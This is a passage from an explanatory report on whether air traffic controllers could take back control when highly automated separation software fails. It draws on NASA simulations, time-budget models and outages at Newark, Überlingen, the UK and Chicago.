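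This result is encouraging for the software, although the controllers worked through the stages in order and so had the most practice by the fourth. It is also a warning about the fallback. If the system failed in the fourth stage and dropped back to the third, the controller would be in charge again, with good tools, but could have 36 aircraft to handle. Controllers in the third stage already had trouble with up to 27.

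The controllers also rated their own situational awareness highest in the fourth stage, at just above 10 on a scale from −5 to 13. This is limited evidence of their actual awareness, because the score also rises when they have less to do. It adds their sense of understanding to their spare mental capacity and subtracts the demand on their attention. These controllers might also have failed to notice a loss of awareness, as those in Willems and Truitt's study did.

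### The test that is missing

None of these studies included a complete loss of the automation. Homola stated that automation failure and situational awareness were outside the scope of the 2007 trial. Prevot and colleagues left abnormal situations to future work. The 2012 study changed the division of work from one stage to the next but did not remove the software during a run.

One reason is that the concept NASA was testing did not rely on the controller as the last line of defence. Prevot and colleagues assign "being the safety net in dire situations" to the automation and leave the controller to provide services and make decisions. The trials tested whether people could work productively alongside such a system, so they are not evidence that people could replace it.

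The evidence is stronger for partial takeovers. In the 2010 study, controllers routinely accepted single conflicts from the software, and none of the losses began as a conflict that the software had caught early. In *Feasibility of Mixed Equipage Operations in the Same Airspace*, Kopardekar, Smith and colleagues went further by having controllers manually handle aircraft without data link while software managed the rest. The number of aircraft without data link rose steadily during each run, from about 5 to 20. This is a useful model for gradually returning traffic to human control, but in a sudden failure the controller would have no such build-up and no software to keep the other aircraft out of the way.

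The evidence on whether controllers could take over a whole sector is indirect and mostly unfavourable. The 2007 participants lost control of 90 aircraft even with perfect conflict detection, and the 2010 controllers thought they could hardly have detected conflicts without the software. A direct test would stop the software partway through a three-hour run and record how long the controller took to find the first urgent pair of aircraft, and whether that was soon enough. The test would need to cover both dull and stormy hours and use controllers who did not expect the failure. It would also need to specify what had failed, because losing the conflict solver is very different from losing the conflict list and the data link.

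The wider programme slowed before such questions were settled. *A Review of Function Allocation and En Route Separation Assurance* (Lewis, Aweiss and colleagues, 2016), a NASA survey of some twenty years of work, reported a sense that progress towards using any advanced system in real airspace had stalled. It also cited a 2014 finding by the US Department of Transportation that the FAA had not yet defined how much of the work of separating aircraft it intended to automate.

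## How long does a takeover need, and how much time is there?

A takeover succeeds if the supervisor gains control of the traffic before any two aircraft lose separation. Extra aircraft make this harder because the takeover takes longer and the first conflict tends to come sooner.

### The steps of a takeover

*Managing System Disturbances in ATM* (Shorrock and Straeter, 2004), written for EUROCONTROL, describes how people recover when air traffic control systems fail. It draws on earlier research and about 30 interviews with controllers, supervisors and engineers at European centres. In its framework, controllers detect a disturbance, interpret what it means for the traffic, limit its effects and monitor the result, while engineers diagnose the cause and repair it. If the recovery hasn't worked, they try again unless time has run out, in which case the failure becomes an incident.

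For someone supervising automated traffic, interpretation is likely to be the longest part, so the table divides it into three steps.

| Step | One aircraft or problem | Whole sector |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the failure | The software usually points to the flight | The supervisor sees an alarm, a frozen display or an aircraft doing something odd |
| Work out what is lost | Confirm that the software is still separating the other aircraft | Find out whether conflict detection, data link and the stored flight paths still work |
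| Rebuild the picture | Learn about the flight and the aircraft near its path | Learn about every aircraft, its clearance and any half-finished handoff |
| Rank the problems | There is usually only one | Find the pair that will lose separation first |
| Act | Send one or two clearances, which the software can check | Send many clearances without that check while more aircraft arrive |
| Check the result | See that the pilot complies and the path stays clear | See that no clearance has caused a new conflict, and repeat until the traffic is stable |

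People sometimes act before they understand a problem, or while they are still working it out, according to accident and near-miss data cited by Shorrock and Straeter. If two aircraft are about to collide, it makes sense to turn one before understanding the whole situation. But in a full sector, each quick turn also changes the traffic that the supervisor is trying to understand.

The interviews also revealed delays that a diagram of the steps may not show. A controller who notices a fault may tell a supervisor, who tells the engineers, and their reply comes back through the same chain. Controllers and engineers also describe the same fault in different words. Only two of the centres had written procedures for system failures. At one centre, newer controllers learned that a total loss of radar was impossible, so nobody trained them for it. One controller said it was easy to neglect routine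 traffic when a conflict and a technical fault happened at the same time.

One centre declared manual operations if its flight-data system had not recovered within six minutes of the first warning. If the system recovered within three minutes, controllers hardly noticed. They could wait because they were still separating the traffic themselves, with radar and radio. If the failed system were the one separating the aircraft, the traffic might not stay safe for six minutes.

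The controllers also told Shorrock and Straeter that no system failure had led to a loss of separation. This is reassuring for today's operations, but these controllers already had the picture of the traffic when their equipment failed.

After taking over, a supervisor may have to control traffic by hand for hours, which can be much longer than it takes to gain control. Repaired software needs the current state of every flight, and controllers may be too busy to enter it. At one centre, full recovery from a flight-data failure could be delayed until late at night, when traffic was light.

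### Announced stops, partial failures and silent errors

The National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) distinguishes abrupt, intermittent and gradual failures. An abrupt failure gives people little time to prepare, but they notice it. A gradual failure can pass unnoticed, and an intermittent one is hard to diagnose because it may have stopped by the time somebody looks.

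If an alarm goes off when the software stops, the supervisor can start work at once. One centre in the EUROCONTROL study already has a warning like this, a yellow cross that appears over the frozen radar picture when the system that combines the radar data fails. The difficulty is the amount of work, because every aircraft needs attention.

When only part of the software fails, the person has fewer tasks to take over, but it can be unclear who is doing what. In *Vergleich verschiedener Degradierungsverfahren hoher Automatisierungsstufen in der Flugsicherung*, a 2026 student thesis at the German Aerospace Center, Diedrich compared ways for a "digital controller" to hand aircraft back to a person. Experts looked at mock-ups in which the software's altitude management had failed. In one design, the person took over altitudes while the software kept steering. Some experts found the split confusing,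 while others thought it could save work if the duties were clear. Diedrich concluded that splitting the work this way had no advantage.

The participants also said that accepting aircraft one at a time would be laborious if the failure affected many of them. One suggested a single command for all, which would be faster and make it harder to overlook a flight. Three doubted that they could still trust the rest of the software. The participants were judging short animations that showed little of the surrounding traffic, so these are opinions about a design, not measurements. But the doubt about the software is reasonable, and a supervisor who shares it may take back the whole sector when only one function has failed.

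Silent errors are the hardest to deal with in time. One example from the interviews for EUROCONTROL is two aircraft whose labels have switched places on the display. The controller may find out only when one aircraft appears to obey an instruction meant for the other, and then has to work out which is which. Shorrock and Straeter expected errors like this to make up a growing share of failures, because duplicated equipment makes complete breakdowns rarer while software produces more wrong but believable data.

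If automated software made such an error, the time for a takeover would be running out before the supervisor knew one was needed. The first warning might be the short-term conflict alert, which comes at most two minutes ahead and could also fail if it used the same bad data. A silent error may involve only two aircraft, so an announced stop in a full sector can still be more dangerous. But better displays and faster work can help after an announced stop, while they do little for a supervisor who believes nothing is wrong.

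Procedures can reduce the time spent on diagnosis. Some nuclear plant procedures start from symptoms instead of causes, because operators who misjudged the cause could follow the wrong instructions. The equivalent for a supervisor would be a procedure for what to do when an aircraft isn't following its displayed path, whatever the reason.

### What measured times can tell us

The best figure for a single conflict is 45 seconds, the average in NASA's dark-display experiment, where the software had already found the conflict.

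An experiment by Low and Donohoe (2001) comes closer to simulating the failure of a whole sector. Shorrock and Straeter call it a rare study of how controllers recover. Controllers handled medium to heavy simulated traffic in two London sectors. In one exercise the radar failed completely, and in another the callsigns and altitudes disappeared from the display. The researchers tracked the controllers' eyes and tested their awareness of the traffic.

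When the labels disappeared, the controllers searched the display more slowly and concentrated on the areas around Heathrow and Gatwick, paying little or no attention to the rest. When the radar failed, they kept scanning the blank screen for a while as if the aircraft were still there. Their awareness declined the longer the failure lasted, mostly because they became less sure where the aircraft were. These controllers had been handling the traffic by hand until the failure. Someone supervising an automated system would probably start with a poorer picture of the traffic and might lose it in the same way.

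Endsley and Kaber ran laboratory experiments comparing how quickly people recovered from failures under different divisions of work between person and software. The participants were not controlling real traffic. They recovered fastest when they had been choosing the actions and the software had only carried them out. They took longest when the software had made the decisions, and software that planned ahead caused the most disruption. In automated airspace, planning ahead also keeps traffic free of conflicts for a few minutes after a failure, so it could give supervisors more time to take over but also make them slower to do so.

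Training alone may not remove the delay. In another experiment (Shiff, 1983), people learned to run a simulated industrial process by hand and then supervised software that ran it. When they had to take over, they took longer to bring the process under control than people who had only worked manually.

A change of shift is the closest thing to a whole-sector takeover in normal work, since the relieving controller becomes responsible for all the aircraft at once. But the relieving controller gets a briefing, and the outgoing controller can keep working until the other is ready. A takeover from failed software would therefore need at least as long as a good handover.

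Planners have to decide which response time to use. The National Research Council panel warned that the median and the slowest can lead to very different conclusions. If the median takeover lasts four minutes, a system with a four-minute margin fails in half of its emergencies. The panel also asked how far simulation results apply to real work, because people in an experiment know that something unusual might happen.

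### Time needed against time available

The panel's analysis of recovery compares the time a team needs to make the traffic safe after a failure with the time it has before the traffic becomes dangerous. Safety depends on how far the time available exceeds the time needed.

The National Research Council panel reasoned that more automation usually lets more aircraft into the airspace and sends them along less regular paths. Controllers then find the traffic harder to follow, and their manual skills fade from lack of use. Both effects lengthen the recovery, while closer spacing between aircraft leaves less time to respond. On the panel's graph, the time needed rises with the level of automation and the time available falls. Beyond the point where the two lines cross, people can no longer recover in time.

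Closer spacing between aircraft leaves less time to take over and fewer safe places to turn or climb. The panel noted that in the extreme case no solution exists. A supervisor who reacted faster still couldn't resolve the conflict then.

The panel called its curves plausible but hypothetical, and it had no measurements to show where they cross. It also described effects in the other direction. Software that spreads out bunches of aircraft can increase capacity without making traffic denser, and software that combines information well can improve a controller's awareness. Losing the radar in a nearly empty sector at 3 a.m. is also far less serious than losing it during peak traffic.

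The weakest part of the model is its assumption that available time depends mainly on traffic density. Two aircraft can be close together and still safe for a long time if they are flying parallel paths. Good planning could therefore leave more time for a takeover in a dense sector than in a lightly used one with unresolved conflicts.

### How long do planned paths stay safe?

In NASA's 2004 design, crews could keep flying their planned paths after a failure, and those paths determined how much time the supervisor had to take over. According to Erzberger, these stored paths should stay free of conflict for at least 5 minutes from any given moment, and 10 minutes is more typical.

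The first pair of aircraft to come into conflict determines how much time the supervisor has. If 59 aircraft are clear of each other for 15 minutes but a sixtieth will conflict with one of them in 5, the sector's conflict-free window is 5 minutes. The software might also fail while changing an aircraft's path. In Erzberger's design, calculating a new path, sending it and receiving the pilot's acceptance should normally take less than two minutes. A failure during that time would leave the supervisor with a conflict the software had found but not resolved.

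Bad weather can shorten the window without any warning on the display. The software's checks hold only if the aircraft fly as planned, and pilots will turn away from a storm whether or not the software is working. If 6 of 60 aircraft leave their paths, the checks no longer cover 339 of the 1,770 pairs, almost a fifth. Most of those pairs will still miss each other, but the supervisor doesn't know which. Erzberger wanted the software to limit the number of flights passing through a gap between storms, because several unexpected turns there could create many conflicts at short notice.

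Even in clear weather, pilots who have permission to descend when they choose may begin up to five minutes earlier or later than the software predicts, an error as long as the minimum window. The planned window is therefore dependable only if the software has checked the whole range of possible descents.

The effect of losing data link depends on how many aircraft lose it. If one aircraft loses it, the controller becomes responsible for that flight and can use the software to check a new path before reading it out by radio. If every aircraft in the sector loses it, they continue on the last paths they received, so there is still some time to take over, but it can be extended only by giving instructions by voice.

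In NASA's 2010 simulation, controllers and software together sent about 76 clearances an hour in each sector, or one every 47 seconds, with an average of 24 aircraft. If the number grew in proportion to traffic, 60 aircraft would need one every 19 seconds. Pilots also have to read each clearance back, so there would be hardly any time to correct a mistake or answer a question. Erzberger's design includes a slower but more reliable data link as a backup, which makes the loss of both links less likely.

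EUROCONTROL's Maastricht centre uses a similar time buffer in ARGOS, a system it is developing to find and solve conflicts. Diedrich reports that if an aircraft loses data link or fails to carry out a clearance within two minutes, the system's solutions should keep traffic safe for a set period, giving the controller time to get back into the loop. ARGOS is meant to work without supervision only in light traffic, such as at night, and only when data link works fully on the ground and in the aircraft. In those conditions, a buffer of a few minutes may well be enough.

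### A worked example

Suppose, using illustrative rather than measured numbers, that a supervisor needs 10 seconds to look at an aircraft, read its altitude and clearance, and see where it is going. Scanning 15 aircraft would take 2.5 minutes, and scanning 60 would take 10 minutes.

Suppose also that, with 15 aircraft and no advance planning, one pair would lose separation every 6 minutes if nobody acted. If conflicts grow with the number of pairs, they become almost 17 times as frequent with 60 aircraft, or one about every 21 seconds. By the end of a 10-minute scan, there would have been 28 losses of separation. With only 15 aircraft to scan, the supervisor would usually finish before the first loss of separation.

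Six minutes is a fairly generous assumption. The 2007 workload model predicts a conflict every 2.5 minutes with 15 aircraft in the sector used earlier, although it counts some pairs that would pass slightly farther apart than the legal minimum.

The next table changes one or two assumptions at a time.

| Case | Time to scan | One conflict every | Conflicts during the scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 aircraft | 2.5 minutes | 6 minutes | 0.4 |
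| 60 aircraft | 10 minutes | 21 seconds | 28 |
| 60 aircraft, 5 seconds each | 5 minutes | 21 seconds | 14 |
| 60 aircraft in four times the airspace | 10 minutes | 85 seconds | 7 |
| 60 aircraft, planning removes 90% of conflicts | 10 minutes | 3.6 minutes | 3 |
| 60 aircraft, 5 seconds each, planning removes 90% | 5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | 1.4 |
| 60 aircraft, planning removes 99% | 10 minutes | 36 minutes | 0.3 |

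Scanning faster helps little. To look at all 60 aircraft within 21 seconds, the supervisor would have to spend only about a third of a second on each. Spreading the traffic over more airspace helps more, and is realistic because Erzberger expected a mature system to merge three to five of today's sectors into one. Planning helps most. It would have to remove about 94% of the conflicts among 60 aircraft to bring them down to the rate for 15.

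But planning works only as long as the window lasts. Suppose the supervisor needs half a minute to notice the failure and work out what is lost, and two minutes at the end to deal with the first conflict. A 5-minute window leaves 2.5 minutes for scanning, which is enough for 15 aircraft. A 10-minute window leaves 7.5 minutes, enough for 45. A supervisor who could rely on the typical window might therefore build a picture of three times as many aircraft as a controller handles today.

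The window can make the first few minutes manageable, but keeping those 45 aircraft apart afterwards is harder. Once the planning runs out, a conflict would need solving every 38 seconds, and NASA's controllers took an average of 45 seconds to solve one even when software had found it for them. At 45 seconds each, conflicts alone would take up all of the supervisor's time with about 41 aircraft and half of it with 29.

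The best use of the window may be to empty the sector. If each aircraft takes 20 minutes to cross and no more enter, the number in the sector falls from 60 to 30 after 10 minutes and to 15 after 15 minutes. A conflict would then need resolving every 87 seconds at the end of a 10-minute window, and every 6 minutes soon after. The supervisor could also skip most of the flights that were about to leave. Emptying the sector depends on whether neighbouring sectors can hold or turn back the aircraft already heading in and accept the ones coming out. They may be unable to do either if the same software has failed there too.

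Extra controllers would help if they were already there. Four controllers could scan 15 aircraft each in 2.5 minutes, but they would have to agree on who was responsible for which aircraft and watch for conflicts between their groups. If the staffing plan had relied on automation to cut those positions, the extra controllers would not be available.

These results depend most on how much of the planning survives the failure and how quickly the inflow stops. The supervisor's speed matters less, although it is what training can most directly improve.

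### Asking the controller earlier

For smaller problems, designers can create more time by having the software request help sooner. Nylin, Lundberg and Johansson Westberg propose a way to do this in *Autonomy Degradation Workspace*. In their example, the software could keep two crossing flights apart by turning one slightly to the right, but that would take the flight too close to the next sector. A controller could ask the neighbouring controller for permission. Without it, the software can turn the flight left, which is safe but makes the route longer.

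The software calculates when it needs an answer and subtracts a fixed minimum response time to get the latest time it can send a request, so the controller always has at least that long to respond. Before then, it uses eye tracking and a record of what the controller is doing to look for a moment when the controller isn't busy. It then sends a request for the flight to pass 1.7 nautical miles closer to the boundary than the rules allow, along with a note that it has found no conflicting traffic on the other side. The controller can answer without studying the conflict. If no suitable moment comes or the controller doesn't answer, the software turns the flight left.

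Nylin and colleagues developed this idea using one scripted scenario and imaginary software, and did not time any controllers. They limit it to situations where a missed answer would reduce efficiency but not safety, and leave critical situations to alarms and backup systems. It also can't help when the software stops working. The guaranteed response time is its most useful feature for other takeovers, and SESAR's description of the safeguarder role lacks one.

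A countdown is a simpler way to show how much time is left. Half of the participants in Diedrich's workshop thought a countdown worked satisfactorily before the software handed back a conflict. One participant wanted it to be clear whether zero meant a collision, a loss of separation or the handover itself. One objected that in a real conflict the software should hand over immediately and count down to the closest approach. Half also wanted the controller to receive both aircraft in a conflict with one click.

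### The panel's limit on automation

In 1998, the National Research Council panel recommended extensive automation for tasks with little uncertainty or risk, such as handing a flight to the next sector. For riskier decisions, it recommended that software do no more than suggest a preferred option. These decisions include clearances, because a pilot may be unable to comply or may carry out the instruction wrongly. That limit is level 4 on Sheridan's scale, two levels below where full automation begins.

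The panel would make an exception for a system with more authority if it prevented the loss of vigilance, awareness, skill and teamwork. The system would also have to let people recover from a failure and offer a way to resolve the situation if aircraft lost separation.

The case for this limit is stronger for takeovers than for normal operation. The panel relied on a model without measured values, and in NASA's later simulations, software with more authority separated heavy traffic better than the panel might have expected. But the simulations did not test recovery from a complete failure, which was the panel's main reason for caution.

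Another of its recommendations, that recovery should not depend on skills that are likely to fade, may be harder to meet. Controllers are likely to lose their skill at keeping aircraft separated by hand in a full sector once software does it every day. To follow the recommendation, a designer can have software suggest clearances while people continue to choose them, or give the software more authority and find a way to recover that doesn't require anyone to control the whole sector by hand.

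## What do controllers do today when their systems fail?

When equipment fails, controllers use what they know to keep the aircraft already in their airspace apart, and they have other people send them fewer new ones. In the outages that officials have documented best, controllers relied on their skill for the first minutes or hours, and lighter traffic made the rest of the outage manageable.

### Contingency plans and aircraft already in the air

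The FAA requires every air traffic facility to have a contingency plan and to hold an exercise every year. Managers can keep departures on the ground, increase the spacing between aircraft, route flights around the affected airspace or transfer the airspace to neighbouring facilities. In Europe, national flow managers agree an hourly traffic limit with EUROCONTROL, which then gives flights later take-off times.

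These measures work best on aircraft that have not yet taken off. An aircraft at the gate can wait, but one in the air needs somebody to keep it away from others until it lands or leaves the area. A ground stop at noon does not affect a flight that took off at 11:30 and will reach the sector at 12:15. Controllers in earlier sectors along its route have to hold or reroute that flight while handling their own traffic. European take-off slots apply only to airports in Europe and neighbouring regions, so flights from America or Asia keep coming.

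### Newark: 90 seconds without radar or radio

Controllers in Philadelphia guide flights in and out of Newark, one of the main airports serving New York. On 28 April 2025 they lost radar and radio for about 90 seconds, according to AIN's *Newark ATC Failures Led to Need for Controller Trauma Leave, FAA Says* (2025). Their union said they were "unable to see, hear, or talk to" the aircraft (Fox News, *Air traffic controllers react to FAA tech outage affecting Newark Airport*).

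An aircraft flying at 240 knots covers 6 nautical miles in 90 seconds, twice the 3-mile separation minimum that applies in some lower airspace. During that time the controllers could not help the flights that were in contact only with them. Those flights depended on the instructions and spacing the controllers had given them before the failure, and on their own collision avoidance systems.

The screens failed again at 3:55 a.m. on 9 May, also for about 90 seconds. Muntean's *Air traffic controllers lose radar and radio contact with planes* quotes a controller telling a FedEx crew that the screens had gone black and handing the flight off. That is sensible for one aircraft at that hour. With a dozen arrivals on the frequency, the controller would have had to make a dozen such calls and find somebody able to accept all the flights.

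On 11 May the main data line had another problem, but the backup worked and the radar stayed on. The controllers were worried after the earlier failures and stopped all Newark traffic for about 45 minutes as a precaution, according to WHYY's *Software update keeps Newark airport radar online*. The stop meant that few aircraft would be in the air if controllers had to separate them without radar.

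An outage can also weaken a fallback that relies on a small group of specialists by reducing the number of people available. After the outages, some controllers took time off to recover from the stress, and the FAA (2025) said it could not quickly replace them because the work is so specialised. The Philadelphia team had 22 fully certified controllers. The agency slowed arrivals for weeks, and on 20 May it limited the airport to 28 arrivals and 28 departures an hour during runway works, citing the construction as well as staffing and equipment problems.

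The Philadelphia controllers could not see the aircraft, but they knew where they had told each one to go. If separation software stopped, a supervisor of full automation might still see every aircraft but not know what the software had planned for any of them. In an outage of a minute and a half, knowing the plan is probably more useful than seeing the aircraft, because pilots keep following it.

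### Überlingen: three aircraft and one controller

Light traffic does not make up for every lost system. Late on 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 freighter and a Tupolev 154 airliner collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. The Swiss centre in Zurich was controlling both aircraft. The BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the official German report, describes a control room with several safeguards missing at once.

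Technicians were changing the layout of Zurich's sectors that night. The radar ran in a fallback mode that did not match aircraft symbols to flight plans automatically or show the visual short-term conflict alert. The technicians had also switched off the main telephone lines to neighbouring centres, and the backup telephone system had a fault. One of the two controllers on the night shift had gone to rest, an arrangement that management had tolerated for years.

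The remaining controller was handling three aircraft from two workstations. The 757 and the Tupolev were on one frequency, and a delayed Airbus approaching Friedrichshafen airport was on the other. He tried seven times to telephone the airport about the Airbus.

| Time before the collision | What happened |
|---|---|
| 22 minutes | Technicians switch the radar to fallback mode |
| 5 min 42 s | The 757 levels off at 36,000 feet |
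| 5 min 21 s | The Tupolev crew reports at the same altitude, about 64 nautical miles away |
| 2 min 8 s | A conflict alert goes off at the neighbouring centre in Karlsruhe, whose controllers begin trying to phone Zurich |
| 1 min 43 s | Last moment at which a normal descent by the Tupolev would have kept the required separation |
| 43 s | The Zurich controller tells the Tupolev crew to descend |
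| 36 s | The collision avoidance systems tell the Tupolev crew to climb and the 757 crew to descend |
| 13 s | The 757 crew reports its descent, but the controller does not hear |

The controller eventually found the conflict without the visual alert. According to the BFU, his instruction to the Tupolev to descend came too late to preserve separation, but it would still have prevented the collision if the 757's avoidance system had not also directed that aircraft to descend. The Tupolev crew followed the controller instead of their own avoidance system. The aircraft would have passed safely if both crews had followed their systems, but the international rules of the time were incomplete and partly contradictory about whether the system or the controller took priority.

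Nobody reduced the traffic that night, which may have seemed unnecessary with so few flights, and nobody added staff to the position. The controller remembered that fallback mode required 7 nautical miles of separation instead of 5, but did not know that he had lost the visual alert, which would have warned him about two and a half minutes before the collision. An audible alert sounded 32 seconds before the collision, but nobody in the room heard it. The centre did not regularly train controllers in fallback mode. A system manager and a technical expert were in the control room and might have helped him, but nobody had told him why they were there.

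The controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger and tried eleven times to reach Zurich. They did not warn the crews on the emergency frequency, because the rules required them to coordinate with Zurich first. The BFU thought a broadcast would have caused confusion and very probably would not have prevented the collision.

The accident involved one unresolved conflict between two aircraft, and the controller did not have to take over a sector full of traffic. Software that continuously checked every pair of aircraft would have kept checking this one while the controller tried to phone an airport, so the accident is partly an argument for automation. It is also a warning about relying on one person, alone in a quiet room, who has rarely practised in degraded mode and does not know which safety nets still work, because a supervisor of full automation could be in that position on most nights.

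### The UK: 800 flight plans an hour, or 60

On 28 August 2023, British controllers kept their radar and radios but lost the software that prepares flight plans for them. According to the Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), the software typically processes about 800 plans an hour in busy periods. When it stopped, staff had to type the data in at seven terminals and could process about 60 plans an hour.

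One flight plan caused the failure. The flight, from Los Angeles to Paris, was due to pass two places with the same three-letter code, one in North Dakota and one in northern France. The software confused them and calculated that the flight would leave UK airspace before entering it. It shut down to avoid sending bad data to controllers. The backup then ran the same program on the same plan and shut down too, and the whole sequence took about 20 seconds.

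Controllers could carry on because the next system in the chain stores flight data for the following four hours. They base their decisions on this data, which becomes less accurate as flights change speed, route or altitude. Staff therefore used the terminals mainly to update flights already in the air, and plans for flights still on the ground had to wait. NATS, the company that runs the service, believes it would have needed restrictions after about two hours however much data it had stored, because by then changes come faster than people can type them.

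| Local time | What happened | Limit on flights in UK airspace |
|---|---|---|
| 08:32 | Automatic processing stops and typing begins | None |
| 11:00 | First restrictions take effect | 360 an hour |
| 12:30 | NATS tightens them, two minutes before the stored data runs out | 60 an hour |
| 13:00 | NATS tightens them again | 30 an hour |
| 14:27 | Automatic processing resumes | 30 an hour |
| 15:24 | NATS begins to ease the restrictions | Rising |
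| 18:03 | NATS lifts the last of them | None |

The review panel found no reports of safety incidents caused directly by the failure and called that a significant achievement by the staff. Controllers separated aircraft as usual, data staff kept information on airborne flights up to date, and flow specialists picked out individual flights that could safely depart without a slot. Cutting the traffic kept this work manageable but caused heavy disruption. The failure affected more than 700,000 passengers and others and cost the airlines about £65 million.

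Repairing the software took almost six hours. It was a public holiday, and the engineer who could fully restart the system was on call at home, an hour and a half from the site. Staff didn't contact the manufacturer for more than four hours, and its engineers then found the solution in about 30 minutes. A human fallback may therefore have to last for most of a day, even when a single bad message causes the failure.

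The panel also asked whether more people could replace the software. NATS calculated that typing in 80% of the normal volume of plans would take about 200 extra staff around the clock for the seven busiest months, and that so much typing would introduce too many errors. The panel agreed that neither safety nor cost justified the extra staff. NATS had seven terminals because people normally corrected only the few plans that the software rejected. Full automation could limit the number of controllers in the same way, because an organisation has little reason to employ enough of them to run the whole sector if they normally handle only exceptions.

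### Chicago: neighbours take over a whole centre

Of these cases, the closest to a whole-sector takeover began on 26 September 2014, when a contractor set fire to telecommunications equipment at the FAA's en-route centre near Chicago, forcing the staff to evacuate. According to NATCA's *CFS 2018* (2018), the surrounding facilities had to help clear the flights already in the centre's airspace.

The FAA stopped departures from Chicago's main airports, rerouted high-altitude flights and increased the spacing between aircraft. AIN's *Fire Shuts Chicago ATC Center for Four Days* (2014) reported that airlines cancelled more than 2,000 flights there on the first day, while neighbouring centres kept a small number of aircraft moving in the region. Controllers therefore took over nearly empty airspace and added traffic as they learned how much they could handle.

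The official plan was of little use for that second part. The US Transportation Department Inspector General's audit *FAA’s Contingency Plans and Security Protocols Were Insufficient* (2015) found that the plan was up to date and met the FAA's requirements, but it was meant for short outages with minimal traffic and had no procedure for transferring airspace to other centres. The FAA had dropped that requirement in 2009 because no outage had lasted more than a few hours or disabled radar, communications, automation and flight data together. Staff discarded the plan within hours and built a new one from a 2008 version, dividing the airspace among four neighbouring centres and the approach facilities below it.

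People who knew the work improvised much of what followed. Controllers in Kansas City found they could reach aircraft as far north as Joliet, Illinois, and began drawing new boundaries on a map by hand, according to AOPA, the US association of aircraft owners and pilots. By the fourth day, controllers were running traffic to Chicago's two main airports on a minimal set of routes, while high-altitude flights still went around the area (NATCA, 2016). Chicago's approach facility opened about 30 positions instead of the usual 20.

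The neighbouring facilities also needed Chicago's controllers, because their own did not know Chicago's airspace and procedures. About 180 Chicago controllers travelled to other facilities. Some of them entered flight data by hand, since computers could no longer pass flight plans between the facilities. For each departure from Midway airport, a controller asked the pilot for the route by radio, wrote it on a paper strip, typed it into the computer and phoned the approach facility. Pilots waited 20 to 30 minutes to leave.

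The centre returned to normal on 13 October, 17 days after the fire. Officials there told the inspector general that restoring normal operations was in many respects harder than responding to the failure. The FAA had a spare centre in New Jersey, but it still used older software than Chicago and would have needed at least four weeks to start work.

Training had not prepared controllers for this either. The annual exercises were mostly tabletop discussions or fire drills, and involved support staff more than controllers. FAA officials pointed out that they cannot safely switch off live systems for training. After the fire, the agency set a target of restoring 90% of a centre's normal capacity within 96 hours. More than two years later, the inspector general found that the FAA was still not fully prepared for a major outage, according to AIN's *DOT Watchdog* (2017).

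### Would the same methods work under full automation?

Chicago's neighbours could take over its airspace because their controllers separated traffic by hand every day and Chicago could send them 180 more who knew the routes. Under full automation there might be far fewer such controllers, and SESAR expects them to know individual sectors less well. There would also be more aircraft to clear from a sector, say, 45 instead of 15, and the surrounding sectors might already hold more than anyone could control manually. The software in those sectors could perhaps accept the extra flights faster than human controllers can, unless the same fault had stopped it too.

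These cases show how much organisations rely on reducing traffic, even when their controllers are in practice and the number of aircraft is manageable for people. They cannot show how long a supervisor of an automated system would need to understand the traffic, or how many aircraft would be too many, because controllers were already separating the aircraft themselves. The absence of a collision in Newark also does not prove that another 90 seconds would have been safe.

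Reducing traffic takes time. In the UK failure, restrictions began 17 minutes after the first formal call to EUROCONTROL, and they applied to aircraft that had not yet taken off. The flow managers were in no great hurry because they still had stored data, and a ground stop or a refusal by the next sector to accept handoffs can work faster. But the conflict-free window in Erzberger's design could be as short as 5 minutes. Today a controller covers the gap by continuing to separate the remaining aircraft by hand.

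## Can design and training keep controllers able to take over?

Researchers have tried quizzing supervisors, monitoring their attention, giving tasks back to them, improving their displays and leaving them part of the traffic to control. A remedy helps the human fallback only if it improves what controllers do after the software fails, and does so in traffic that nobody could control by hand. None of the main trials has met both conditions. Most measured alertness, workload or efficiency while the software kept running. An experiment in Delft made the software fail, but used only about 12 aircraft at a time.

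### Questions that keep the supervisor thinking

In the Delft experiment, Kim, Borst and Mulder (*Situation Awareness Prompts*, 2022) tried to keep supervisors mentally involved by asking them questions about the traffic. A window beside the radar display showed a yes-or-no question, a bar counting down 30 seconds and a running count of right and wrong answers. A new question appeared about every 100 seconds. The easier set tested perception and comprehension, for example whether an aircraft was a heavy type. The harder set tested comprehension and projection, for example whether a conflict would become critical in a certain number of minutes.

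Professional controllers were not available, so eight staff and students from the university's aerospace faculty took part, all of whom had used similar simulations before. They watched software run a simplified sector in which every aircraft flew at 29,000 feet. After 7 or 29 minutes an alarm sounded, the software and the questions stopped, and the participants had to control the traffic themselves for four minutes by changing headings and speeds with a mouse. They had four conflicts to deal with in that time. The simulation ran at double speed to keep them busy enough. Each person experienced four failures, one for each combination of question type and watching time.

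Workload jumped when the software failed. About a minute later, participants reported a smaller jump if they had been answering the harder questions rather than the easier ones, and the difference was clearest after 29 minutes of watching. But they did not control the traffic any better. They gave about as many instructions after the harder questions as after the easier ones, and the short-term conflict alert was active for about as much of the time. Nobody lost separation in any run, so the experiment could not show an improvement on the most important measure. With only eight participants, it could also have missed a moderate effect on the other measures.

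How long the participants watched affected how close the aircraft came to each other. After 29 minutes, the participants also varied more in how many heading instructions they gave, and Kim and colleagues suspect that some had stopped paying attention.

Every run included questions, so the experiment did not test whether asking the supervisor questions is better than asking none. The answers are also a poor measure of awareness, because participants found some of the harder questions unclear and guessed.

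Twelve aircraft is also fewer than the 15 that Erzberger thought a controller could safely monitor. On a single level, 12 aircraft form 66 pairs, compared with 990 for 45 aircraft. The participants knew that the software might fail, and saw it fail four times in less than 90 minutes. A supervisor who has not seen a failure for years would probably react more slowly.

Kim and colleagues concluded that their tool might not suit a working control room, because it distracts people, does not help them understand the software and gives them no practice at controlling aircraft. It would also work poorly in heavy traffic. If 45 aircraft each take 20 minutes to cross a sector, only 12 questions would come up while they crossed, and the supervisor could answer them all without thinking about most of the flights. The researchers suggest using the tool in training instead, where the software would demonstrate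 the work and the questions would direct trainees to what matters. That seems a better use, since an interruption in a simulator puts nobody at risk.

### Giving tasks back when attention fades

Adaptive automation changes how much the software does according to the supervisor's state. Unlike questions asked on a timer, it doesn't interrupt an alert supervisor as often as a drowsy one. The European project MINIMA, led by the German Aerospace Center (DLR), used adaptive automation to counter fading attention. According to CORDIS, the project assumed that nobody can guarantee error-free automation, so a person has to monitor it and step in.

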